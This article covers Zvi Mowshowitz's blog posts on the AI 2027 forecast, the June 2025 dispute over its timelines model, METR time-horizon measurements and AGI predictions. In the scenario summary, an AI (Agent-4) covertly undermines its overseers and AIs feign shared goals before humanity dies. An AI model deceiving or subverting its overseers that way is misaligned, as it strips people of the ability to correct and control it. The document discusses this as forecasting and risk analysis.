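# Don't Worry About the Vase on AI 2027 and AI timelines

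## AI 2027 and the blog's first response in April 2025

Don't Worry About the Vase is a newsletter about artificial intelligence, written by Zvi Mowshowitz. Its main feature is a numbered weekly digest in which he quotes other people's comments on AI, often at length, and responds to them. Between digests he publishes longer pieces on single subjects. Many posts also appear on LessWrong, a discussion forum where AI risk is a major topic. In the first half of April 2025, Don't Worry About the Vase (2025) published digest number 111, a disappointed review of Meta's new Llama models, a piece on Google's safety plan and another on OpenAI. Two more posts that month discussed AI 2027, a forecast that had come out a few days earlier.

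### The scenario

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month story about the near future in which AI overtakes people in 2027. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) offered it as their best guess at what the arrival of superhuman AI might look like. They said they were aiming for predictive accuracy and were not recommending anything.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement terms when he left the company, at the risk of losing equity he had already earned. Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting initiative. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean was finishing a computer science degree at Harvard. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, volunteered to turn the group's material into something people would want to read. The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises, wargames in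 which players take the roles of governments and companies, and took comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw it away and started over.

*AI 2027* drew attention partly because of Kokotajlo's forecasting record. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, in which he predicted chain-of-thought reasoning, export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. "He got it all right," Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, but he then acknowledged that the export controls came in late 2022, not in mid-2024 as predicted, and that the expected rise in AI-written propaganda never happened.

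The new story begins in mid-2025, when companies are selling AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer on their own. The agents are clumsy as personal assistants, but as coders they begin to work more like employees, taking instructions over a chat channel and sometimes saving their users days. A fictional company, OpenBrain, is three to nine months ahead of its rivals and builds the largest datacenters in the world. Its Agent-1 takes 4 × 10^27 operations to train, 200 times as many as GPT-4. OpenBrain then sets its agents to work on AI research. Better AI does better research, which produces still better AI, with people less and less involved. This loop is called recursive self-improvement, and everything that happens in the story's 2027 depends on it.

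AI 2027 marks AI progress with milestones. A superhuman coder does the coding work of an AI company's best engineers, faster and more cheaply. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is so useful that a company would rather lose all its human researchers, even the best, than lose the AI. Superintelligence is AI better than the best people at approximately everything. The project also uses top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, for AI that beats top human experts at virtually all mental tasks and could automate all white-collar work. Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) vary, but it usually means AI that can do about everything a person can do mentally. Kokotajlo guessed that superhuman coders would speed up algorithmic progress, the search for better ways to use the same hardware, about five times, and superhuman researchers about 25 times. Because hardware would not speed up too,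 the fivefold gain would amount to about 2.5 times overall.

By June 2027 most of OpenBrain's human staff have little left to contribute. Nobody wants to stop because China is racing to catch up, and the White House draws close to the company. *AI 2027: What Superintelligence Looks Like*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how Agent-4 then quietly undermines the people overseeing it while it prepares to shape its successor. OpenBrain finds evidence of this, but not proof, and has to decide how to respond. In the "race" ending it applies a shallow fix that makes the warning signs go away. The AIs keep pretending to share human goals, and eventually everyone dies. In the "slowdown" ending the company goes back to an earlier stage and successfully rebuilds its AI so that people can read and trust its reasoning, which takes a few months. The authors wrote the race ending first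 and added the other to depict a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

### What the date in the title meant

The authors' mode, the single most likely year for AGI, was 2027, but their medians were later. A median is the date by which a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of having arrived. It can be much later than the mode because AGI could arrive decades later than expected but cannot arrive before today. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 12% to 2029, 10% to 2030 and the rest to later years. The mode is 2027 and the median is 2030.

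In a follow-up post, *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, the AI Futures Project explained the gap between its scenario and its own expectations. Suppose a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each have a 30% chance of happening, and each would slow AI down. None is likely enough to include in a story of the most likely course of events. But if they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The single most probable path is therefore smoother and faster than what one should expect.

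A footnote gave the later medians from the start, and Alexander subtitled the introduction "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He also told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was only about a 20% chance of things going that fast. Many readers still took the title as an unqualified prediction, and in November 2025 the authors added a note to the front page to correct them. Mowshowitz was imprecise too. He introduced AI 2027 as an attempt at "a baseline or median scenario", though he reported Alexander's 20% estimate in the same post.

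### The first post

Mowshowitz disclosed ties to the project near the top of the post. Mowshowitz had played its wargame and reviewed the website before publication, offering some minor notes. As a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which makes grants on its recommenders' advice, Mowshowitz had also ranked the project as the top charity of the round, and "would do it again". The post's later claim that the research is far better than anything else of its kind therefore comes from a backer of the project.

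The post goes through Patel's three-hour interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander by timestamp, with Mowshowitz's comments underneath. It argues that people who hear only "AGI in three years" can do little more than agree or disagree, whereas a scenario lets them follow the steps until the first one that looks wrong, and then say why.

Some critics used the scenario in roughly that way. One LessWrong reader, commenting under Mowshowitz's second post, accepted the story only until June 2027. The reader expected that people would still be better than AI at tasks that take a week or longer, because real-world feedback is slow and experiments on week-long tasks use a lot of computing power. Max Harms, in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), praised the emphasis on recursive self-improvement but doubted that one American company would be so clearly ahead. The project answered that when progress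 is that fast, a lead of a few months becomes a large gap in ability. Alexander had said that the team wanted people to read the scenario, decide it was totally wrong and write their own. Lunt quoted the remark in *My AI Predictions for 2027* and did just that. In June the forecasting site Metaculus opened a tournament based on the scenario, which ChristianWilliams announced on LessWrong in *Forecast AI 2027* (2025).

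Mowshowitz also called the scenario conservative "in important senses", even though humanity may be extinct within a few years in it. AI 2027 assumes that existing trends continue and that nothing especially strange happens. Its AIs mostly organise a workforce and run experiments the way people do, only faster, although a superintelligence would presumably find better ways. Patel asked whether AIs that match human thinking and hold all of human knowledge might make many discoveries at once. Kokotajlo said the scenario contained nothing of the kind, so it might be too slow.

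This is fair, but it covers only errors in one direction. That the trends will continue is also an assumption. One reader replied that extending a newborn's growth curve the same way would have the child swallowing the sun by 2040. By the project's own calculations about shocks, something will more likely than not interrupt the trend. The scenario's assumption of a smooth path to very capable AI is rather bold, even though its assumptions about what such AI could do are cautious.

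Mowshowitz held back a full list of disagreements, saying that a third post might follow for that purpose. No such post seems to have appeared. When the blog took up the scenario again at length, in June 2025, the subject was an outside critique of the timelines model behind it. Some of the disagreements are scattered through the first post anyway, and most of them make the story faster or more dangerous:

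- Copies of one AI would work together well from the start, since at worst they could borrow human institutions. Patel had expected them to need a long time to build a working bureaucracy, and Kokotajlo had allowed them some time for trial and error.
- "Research taste", the knack of picking the right experiment, could come sooner than in the story if companies made a push for it.
- The happy ending needs luck. Kokotajlo put the chance of catastrophe at about 70% and Alexander at about 20%, partly because Alexander thought AI might turn out well-behaved by default. Mowshowitz was close to certain that it would not.
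- Even well-behaved AI might leave people with no say. In the wargame, Mowshowitz's group had ended up doing whatever the superintelligences advised, and Mowshowitz took this as a sign of how control would slip away without anybody seizing it.

Mowshowitz was more hopeful about career national security officials. Based on private conversations, he expected them to take the dangers seriously when the time came, as long as politicians had not gutted their agencies first.

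### The reactions, and the worry about self-fulfilling prophecy

A day later, Mowshowitz published the second post, which collects what other people had said. It opens with Kevin Roose's article in *The New York Times* and then covers the sceptics.

Timothy Lee, a journalist who covers AI, could not see which military breakthroughs would come from intelligence alone. He argued that someone with an idea for a new missile or drone still has to build prototypes, test them and set up factories, which an AI in a datacenter cannot do. Patel had pressed a similar point in the interview, and Mowshowitz replied that an AI better than people at everything is also better at tinkering, and that people will carry out what it suggests. A reader of the second post added that software takes up much of the work on modern weapons, and that a very good AI engineer would catch many design faults before anyone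 built the first prototype. Both replies are reasons to expect Lee's steps to take less time, but the steps would still be needed. How long the physical steps take is a large part of the argument over takeoff, the speed at which AI goes from roughly human-level research to far beyond it.

Other readers had the same argument about electricity. One thought AI companies could outbid other industries for power. Another answered that money can't instantly produce transformers or substations, and that companies could not meet more than 100 gigawatts of new demand by 2027 even if they built their own plants.

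Saffron Huang, who works on the societal impacts of AI at Anthropic, objected mainly to the attempt to predict AI outcomes accurately, rather than to the forecast itself, and called it "highly counterproductive for good outcomes". Huang argued that the authors make a frightening future look inevitable by parading their forecasting credentials and telling one smooth story, which hides the places where somebody could still change it. In *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, a podcast conversation from Reboot, Huang described two ways this could do damage. People who might have acted can lose heart, as a friend in AI safety did after reading the scenario. Hype can also be self-fulfilling, when investors fund whatever they have heard will win and it wins because of their money. The host contrasted guesses about the next pope, which don't affect the conclave, with climate projections, which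 scientists usually publish together with actions people can take.

The authors had anticipated this. In a footnote that a commenter quotes in *SE Gyges' Response to AI 2027*, they acknowledge that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of a self-fulfilling prophecy, but say "We emphatically are not doing this". Reboot reports that Kokotajlo told Huang much the same. He said the team did not expect to have much influence and would offer policy proposals later, when readers understood where things were heading by default. They preferred a broad public conversation to using private influence with a handful of powerful people.

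Huang had the stronger case on influence. Almost a million people visited the site within weeks, team members gave talks at Harvard and at OpenAI, and Vice President JD Vance said he had read the scenario. But none of this shows how the scenario changed readers' views. The disclaimer in the footnote doesn't show it either, because it only covers what was intended, and Huang's complaint was about effects. Mowshowitz's case for concrete scenarios also depends on how readers respond. It assumes they will argue with the steps, as Lunt and Harms did, while Huang had in mind readers who conclude that the matter is closed.

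Huang also doubted that all the detail made the forecast easier to test, suggesting that if an event due in November 2025 failed to happen, the authors would say that the general trend had held. Mowshowitz partly agreed. He predicted that people would disagree a lot about the scenario's accuracy no matter how accurate it was, unless it proved completely wrong.

### The Kulveit bet

Mowshowitz may help settle that disagreement. The AI Futures Project had invited sceptics to bet against it, and found that most offers were about whether AI would take off in 2027 or 2028. The first two bets it confirmed included one of these, in which Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that no superhuman coder would exist by the end of 2028. In the other, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit bet that by April 2028 AI 2027 would look less accurate than *What 2026 Looks Like*. The judges will be some subset of Mowshowitz,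 the forecasting scholar Philip Tetlock, Daniel Eth and the top three AI systems of the day.

It is unclear who offered the odds. As the project states the terms, it collects $800 if the new scenario proves as accurate as the old one, and Kulveit collects $100 if it does not. That means Kulveit is offering 8 to 1, and the bet favors the project if its chance of winning is better than one in nine. Yet the next sentence is a complaint that "offering 8:1 odds here is criminal" and amounts to giving Kulveit money, which makes more sense if the project had put up the $800. In that case the project would need to be about 89% sure of matching one of the best-regarded AI forecasts.

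## The dispute over the timelines model in June 2025

AI 2027 came with five research supplements, one of which estimated when the superhuman coder, the story's first milestone, would arrive. In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a very long critique of that supplement. Mowshowitz replied almost point by point in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. Much of the argument is about a few lines of arithmetic and whether there were good reasons for the numbers used in them.

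### How the model dated the superhuman coder

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, count an AI system as a superhuman coder if an AI company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. They forecast when this will happen in two ways, both of which rely on measurements by METR, an independent organisation that tests what AI systems can do.

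Bloom, Broadley and colleagues at METR (2025), including Jurkovic, timed skilled people on a collection of mostly software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that the AI completes with 50% reliability. Requiring 80% reliability gives a much shorter horizon. In March 2025, the best models had a horizon of about an hour at 50%, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was only 15 minutes at 80%.

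The simpler method extends this trend until it reaches the horizon a superhuman coder would need. If the horizon doubles every D months, growing from H₀ to H takes

D × log₂(H/H₀) months.

Growth is superexponential if each doubling takes less time than the one before. If each takes a fraction r less, n doublings take

D × (1 − (1 − r)ⁿ)/r months.

As n grows, (1 − r)ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds D/r. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time.

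For example, growth from 1 hour to 167 hours, a working month, takes about 7.4 doublings. With an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, that is 33 months at a steady pace and 24 months if r is 0.1. Lifland and Jurkovic used the same doubling time and r, but they started from 15 minutes because they wanted 80% reliability. For the final horizon, Jurkovic thought a month and a half of work would be enough, while Lifland chose ten years, mainly to allow for the difference between METR's tasks and real work.

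| Start and target | Doublings | Steady doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour to 167 hours (illustration) | 7.4 | 33 months | 24 months |
| 15 minutes to 250 hours (Jurkovic) | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes to 20,000 hours (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

The simulation picked most of its inputs at random from wide ranges and repeated the calculation many times. Lifland gave exponential growth a 45% chance, superexponential growth 45%, and slowing growth 10%. The simulation then added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one because companies have better models in-house than they release. It also let AI speed up AI research, which added a second source of superexponential growth to every run, so even the runs labelled "exponential" curved upward. Lifland's median was August 2027.

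Lifland put more weight on the other method, benchmarks and gaps. It starts with a forecast of when AI will "saturate" RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering tasks, by scoring about as well as the best human could in eight hours, then adds time for the abilities such an AI would still lack. Lifland allowed 18 months to reach month-long projects, three more for large codebases, and six for working from a vague description with no tests to check the result. Further allowances, including 5.5 months for anything overlooked, bring the total to about three and a half years at the 2024 pace of progress. The simulation shortens this time as AI begins to help. Lifland's median was December 2028. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch used the same method with their own numbers and got 2032.

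### titotal's objections

titotal thought the case for superexponential growth was very thin. Lifland and Jurkovic had pointed out that METR's doubling time was 3.5 months in 2024–2025, against seven months over the whole period since 2019. titotal answered that this could be a blip, or a switch to a faster but steady trend. They had also argued that, for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks seems a smaller step than going from one day to two days. titotal doubted it, particularly for AI, which learns from examples and has far more examples of short tasks. A third argument was that companies now release models sooner after training them. titotal showed that this points the other way: if older models sat unreleased for longer, the real gaps between models were longer than the release dates suggest, and progress was slower.

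The shape of the curve was also in dispute. With D at 4.5 months and r at 0.1, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, wherever it starts. A Reddit user had started the simulation at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and it still gave a 5.8% chance of a superhuman coder in 2025. This is because starting 60 billion times lower adds 36 doublings, which delay reaching Jurkovic's target by only about 15 months. After 45 months, the formula no longer makes sense. When titotal used the formula to calculate the horizon in 2030, the result was a complex number.

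Lifland and Jurkovic had included no uncertainty in the starting horizon or in r, although r was one of the most influential numbers in the model. METR had only 11 data points at the time, and titotal fitted two superexponential curves to them about equally well. One curve reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other reached a horizon of a few months.

The AI 2027 website also included a graph of the trend, which its authors shared widely. The caption described each doubling as 15% easier, instead of 10%. Lifland confirmed to titotal that the model had not produced the graph. Titotal also found that the simulation for the benchmarks-and-gaps method did not use the curve fitted to RE-Bench scores. The forecasters had entered their own saturation dates instead.

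### What Mowshowitz granted and rejected

Mowshowitz agreed that nearly all the inputs should have been uncertain, and said most AI forecasts have this fault. But he complained that titotal treated the missing uncertainty as a reason to expect only later dates, when it could also mean earlier ones. A reader replied that the milestone could be late by much more than it could be early. Lifland and Jurkovic report that when Lifland put a range on r, the median of each method moved by only one month.

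Mowshowitz also accepted that the nanosecond test had exposed a real fault, but thought it was easy to fix. The argument for superexponential growth concerns AIs that can already do some useful work alone, so the effect should not start until horizons reach at least a few minutes. The published runs all began at 15 minutes. He thought the infinity was acceptable because a model that has reached a singularity can be allowed to output nonsense.

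This only partly answers titotal, because the forecast date also changes little across realistic target horizons. Lifland's target is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's, but reaching it takes less than eight months longer if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, compared with 28 months longer at a steady pace. Anyone who accepts the 10% reduction has settled much of the forecast date before considering what AI can do now or what a superhuman coder would need.

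Mowshowitz firmly agreed with the project that long tasks get easier. He argued that somebody who can reliably keep a project going for a year has solved most of what it takes to keep one going for ten, except that people age and their priorities change. An AI has neither problem, and if it can recover from its mistakes, they need not pile up over a longer task. I think this is a decent argument that doublings get easier at some point, but it doesn't establish the rate or starting date, both of which the model needed.

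Mowshowitz found titotal technically right about the speedup from AI research. Run backwards, the model implied that algorithmic progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic estimated that AI tools had sped it up by 3–30%. Mowshowitz wondered how much the mismatch mattered, since AI might help little until it crosses some threshold and a lot afterwards. In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed a bug in this part of the code. Halfway to a superhuman coder, research should have been 1.87 times as fast as without AI, but the code made it 3.06 times as fast. The bug also made this multiplier fall below 1 as one goes back in time, when it should have approached 1, which was the problem titotal had complained about. It had made the median forecast about nine months too early.

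Mowshowitz was less sympathetic to the objections about RE-Bench. titotal complained that the forecast simply assumed a maximum score of about 2. Mowshowitz replied that forecasters have to justify a choice only if it affects the result, and that any ceiling above human performance gives much the same answer. The choice could have mattered, because AI would never saturate the benchmark if the ceiling were below 1.5. But the benchmark's creators had estimated ceilings that average 1.67, which makes such a low one unlikely. Mowshowitz agreed that the forecast should have said that the saturation dates were the forecasters' own judgement, and he thought Jurkovic's dates were unreasonably early.

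Mowshowitz was more worried than titotal about one discrepancy. Lifland and Jurkovic gave very different estimates of the horizon needed in the first method, but identical ranges for the first horizon milestone in the second. titotal had called this weird and moved on, while Mowshowitz wanted to know how the two sets of numbers could be consistent.

Mowshowitz preferred something like the first method, with more uncertainty about how strong the superexponential effects are and when they begin. He would have kept the list of gaps only as an aid to intuition. That put him closer to titotal than to Lifland, since titotal thought the second method was worse in many ways. He still held that the criticisms changed "only the price", not the basic findings. He thought the superhuman coder could plausibly arrive in 2027, though his median was substantially later.

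The two also disagreed about what such a model is for. titotal objected to people basing life decisions on "shoddy toy models". Mowshowitz answered that people have to decide anyway, and that a rough model with stated probabilities is better than making something up. But titotal had also suggested choosing plans that hold up under a very wide range of outcomes, an option Mowshowitz did not address in his reply.

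### The argument about tone

Mowshowitz repeatedly thanked titotal for the substance of the critique but disliked its framing. Its title and opening both called the timelines model "bad". He thought the introduction and conclusion offered "vibes" to people who would not read the rest, and lowered the project's status. The economist Tyler Cowen then shared the critique under the heading "Modeling errors in AI doom circles" and said it showed that such work needs traditional peer review. Mowshowitz replied that a detailed public critique was peer review.

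One commenter on LessWrong called the complaint about the title an "isolated demand for rigor", a standard applied to only one side. The commenter argued that AI 2027 had also set out to change what people regard as prestigious, with gripping storytelling and a media campaign, and that Mowshowitz had not objected. Another commenter, who had been involved in AI 2027, replied that the project had done nothing as crude as putting "bad" in a title, and that dozens of people had reviewed the scenario first. The first commenter did not think AI 2027 had done anything wrong, and only wanted both sides held to the same standard.

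The charge of inconsistency seems fair. Mowshowitz backed the project, and in April he had praised the scenario without a similar complaint about how its authors promoted it. His critics also had a good point about peer review. One reader noted that most people who would ever read AI 2027 had read it before titotal's critique appeared. Lifland said in the same discussion that almost none of the scenario's reviewers had looked at the timelines write-up, that the write-up had received perhaps 5% as much effort as the scenario, and that nobody had raised titotal's criticisms beforehand.

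### What Lifland conceded and changed

Lifland replied on LessWrong for himself and Kokotajlo, and awarded titotal $500 from the project's bounty for finding errors. He agreed that the graph did not represent the model and dropped the argument about release delays. He also accepted that RE-Bench perhaps didn't belong in the second method, and promised to explain that the "exponential" runs accelerate too. He said the team had not looked closely at the objection to the research speedup, the part with the bug, and probably would not, since the objection mostly concerned the old version.

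He conceded little on the main question. He acknowledged that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary, but said forecasters have to model things for which they have no data yet, and called the model the "least bad" one available. Mowshowitz agreed, but added that even the least bad model is useless if it falls below some minimum standard. He thought this one met that standard. Lifland first wrote that the critique would not significantly change the team's median, but later edited this to say that it plausibly could.

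Lifland had already revised the model. Mowshowitz described the revision as a response to a draft of titotal's critique, but Lifland and Jurkovic date it to 7 May and credit another critic, Peter Johnson, with suggesting or inspiring all the changes. The revision moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to February 2029 on the first method, and from December 2028 to March 2030 on the second. The largest change, which added 13 months on the first method, was to model diminishing returns in research better. The new version also made superexponential growth more likely to begin as horizons lengthen, which partly answers the nanosecond objection. It still gave a 25–40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027.

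Kokotajlo also corrected Mowshowitz on when his median had moved to 2028, which was before AI 2027 came out, not afterwards. The team had chosen 2027 when it was still his median. Later modelling helped push his median back, but they left the story alone because rewriting it would have taken a lot of time and changed little. The model was therefore more of a check on the scenario than its source. Several commenters said readers had assumed the reverse. In December 2025 the team added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

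### METR's measurements since then

The first real test came with GPT-5 in August 2025. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, posted METR's result on LessWrong, a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% reliability and 25 minutes at 80%. A commenter replied that this was strong evidence against AI 2027's superexponential line, which showed four hours at 80% by the end of the year. That line came from the publicised graph, and GPT-5 was far behind it. The model's central inputs give roughly half an hour at 80% for August, slightly more than GPT-5 achieved, and a little over an hour for December, whether or not each doubling takes less time than the last.

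Growth has sped up since. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. METR's plot later showed horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) then updated the plot on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer, and some abilities are still growing exponentially.

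A four-month doubling time is slightly faster than the 4.5 months that Lifland and Jurkovic assumed, and much faster than the older seven-month pace. It is harder to tell whether the doubling time keeps shrinking, because after 20 months a steady trend slightly faster than the one they assumed looks similar to an accelerating one. Starting from one hour in March 2025, a steady 4.5-month doubling time gives 22 hours by November 2026, or 48 hours if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last. A steady four-month doubling time gives 32 hours, which is within a factor of about 1.5 of both.

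The measurements are too rough to decide between these curves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which is about the ratio between 22 and 48 hours.

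There is also some evidence on whether longer tasks get easier. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with human working time. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so an AI improving at a constant rate would pass through that range quickly and appear to accelerate. This weakens the argument from the speedup of 2024–2025. Outside that range, each doubling of task length adds about the same amount of difficulty, as titotal would expect. However, the claim that longer tasks get easier was mostly about tasks of weeks and months, and METR has few long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, only 31 took eight hours or more.

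The horizons also don't show how well AI does on work that is hard to score. Epoch AI, a research group, found recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark horizons with OpenAI's data on its own internal work. At 80% reliability, Naam's benchmark-based estimate for the best models was 26.7 hours, 133 times the horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI. Lifland had allowed for a twentyfold difference between METR's tasks and real work. The ratio is uncertain because Naam's benchmark figure is reconstructed from another index, but a gap close to 133-fold would move the forecast for the superhuman coder later on either curve.

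The other source of superexponential growth, AI speeding up AI research, now has better support. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses a METR report from earlier in November which found that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because AI was doing some of the research. If horizons start to grow even faster, this speedup could be the reason, and the curve alone would not show whether longer tasks had also become easier.

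## How the blog uses Metaculus and AI company leaders' predictions

Instead of modeling AI timelines themselves, most people borrow a date, often from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' probability forecasts into one community estimate, or from the heads of AI companies. Mowshowitz's posts mention both. In April 2025 he passed on an argument that used Metaculus as a record of changing opinion, and by November 2026 he was telling readers that they should have listened to company insiders sooner.

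### What the Metaculus questions ask

Metaculus has two long-running questions about AGI. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) is the easier one. Among other things, a single AI system has to pass a Turing test, in which judges chat with it and try to tell it from a person. It also has to reach the 75th percentile on the math section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten SAT papers.

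Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) is stricter. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the rules, which describe a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to expose the machine and can send it text, images and audio. Longterm Wiki lists the other requirements as a robotics test, exam questions from many subjects (MMLU) and programming problems (APPS).

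These tests are a poor stand-in for what most people mean by AGI. They are fairly short, so an AI could pass every one and still be unable to do months of office work. An AI could also do mathematics far beyond the SAT and fail to meet the easier question's criteria because it saw too many SAT papers in training, or because nobody ran the Turing test. The forecast date can therefore move when people change their minds about robots or about how strictly Metaculus will apply the rules, even if their view of AI in general stays the same. Some forecasters may be ignoring the rules and entering the year they expect "AGI".

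The answers from late October 2025 suggest something like this was going on. The median for weakly general AI was October 2027, and forecasters expected superintelligence 32.8 months later, in mid-2030, but the median for general AI was June 2033. Together, these forecasts put superintelligence three years before general AI. Only 332 people had answered the superintelligence question, against about 1,800 for general AI, and medians from separate questions don't strictly add up, but three years is a lot to explain that way. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that prediction markets and Metaculus are "constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria". He now prefers AI forecasters, which match or beat top humans on ordinary questions, though he says researchers still have to find out how well they do on unusual ones.

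### A forecast that went out and came back

In early 2025, the median forecast for general AI was April 2030, and the middle half ran from October 2026 to April 2038. In April, Harms wrote for MIRI that the AGI forecasts on Metaculus and Manifold both peaked around the end of 2027 and had medians in 2031. He used them as a baseline for AI 2027, whose dates were close enough to them that readers could not dismiss the scenario as an outlier, although he admitted that comparing superhuman coders with AGI was "apples-to-oranges".

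Mowshowitz's first post on AI 2027 that month treated Metaculus differently. In the interview, Patel had asked why optimists about AI had been wrong before and what was taking so long. Alexander answered that AI had consistently beaten most predictions, and pointed to Metaculus, where forecasters kept having to move their dates earlier. Mowshowitz reported this without objecting, and added that it was still a good question why things had not gone even faster. Alexander's argument relies only on the direction in which forecasts were moving, so the weak definitions matter less to it than to someone who wants a date.

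The Metaculus median for general AI then moved later, reaching June 2033 by late October 2025. By then, the median for weakly general AI was ten months later than the December 2026 date forecast in late 2024. In early December 2026, the estimate for general AI was 15 April 2030, less than two weeks from its early 2025 value. Anyone who had used this estimate as a baseline would have added about three years to their timeline and then removed them.

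### What the company leaders predicted

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the most testable prediction. On 10 March 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations that in three to six months the world would be one "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code". In twelve months, he said, AI might be writing essentially all of it, though programmers would still specify what they wanted. *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) omitted the "might" in a photo caption, which reported Amodei as saying that AI would be writing all code by the same time next year.

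Seven months later, the prediction had not come true even at Anthropic, according to Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*. Some teams had reached 90%, but AI wrote roughly half of the code merged into shared codebases across the company. Redwood, which works on AI safety, guessed that the prediction would take nine to 15 months to come true. John Gruber had saved the prediction for its first anniversary, expecting to laugh at it. In Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), he concluded that Amodei had not been exactly right but was not far off.

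Redwood guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of little value. A reader doubted that this applied to companies that review code before merging it, and expected at least a fourfold gain.

Amodei's larger predictions are harder to score because the target changed. On Patel's podcast in August 2023, he predicted that in two or three years an AI could pass for "a generally well educated human" in an hour's conversation. In February 2025, he wrote that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" was possible by 2026 or 2027 and almost certain by 2030. The Effective Altruism Forum's page for *The case for AGI by 2030* includes both statements, with the comment that they describe different things and could reasonably have different dates.

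According to a TechCrunch headline of 29 October 2025, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman promised a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. That could mean anything from a competent junior colleague to AI 2027's superhuman AI researcher. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has been more cautious. JLW Newsletter's *AGI Forecasting* reports that he has stuck to a 50% chance of AGI by 2030 while defining AGI more strictly than other company heads do. His forecast is close to the Metaculus median, though his definition of AGI is harder to meet than the one Metaculus uses.

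### Whether insiders deserve belief

A company that says powerful AI is near will find it easier to raise money, so its chief executive might say so whatever the evidence. Redwood made a narrower version of this objection. It was less troubled by Amodei's bold March prediction than by his reluctance to admit that it had missed. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then narrowed this to "many teams" when Benioff pressed him. Redwood pointed out that he had an incentive to suggest that he had been right and that AI was moving fast. It worried that Anthropic would be just as slow to admit it if powerful AI failed to arrive by early 2027. It advised readers to discount his offhand remarks but to believe specific claims in system cards,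 the technical documents that companies publish with new models, because more people check them.

Mowshowitz came closest to answering the objection in November 2026, after METR reported that AI was substantially speeding up research at Anthropic. Many readers were shocked and shortened their timelines. Their shock surprised Mowshowitz, who wrote that people with access to the companies' private information "were already shouting from the rooftops" that it pointed to short timelines and a grim situation. He thought readers should have expected METR's staff to react the same way when they saw it. In his view, anyone making a major update now was probably right to, but must have made a mistake earlier. He had already made his own major updates and made only minor ones this time.

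This doesn't deal with the incentive. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that AI is greatly speeding up Anthropic's research. Insiders would say it is 95% of the time if that were true, and 80% of the time if it were false, because the claim suits them. Hearing them say it should therefore raise the reader's estimate only to 54%. Suppose METR then investigates, and would confirm a real speedup 90% of the time and a false one 20% of the time. If METR confirms the speedup, the reader's estimate should rise from 54% to 84%. This is a large update, but it doesn't mean the earlier estimate was a mistake.

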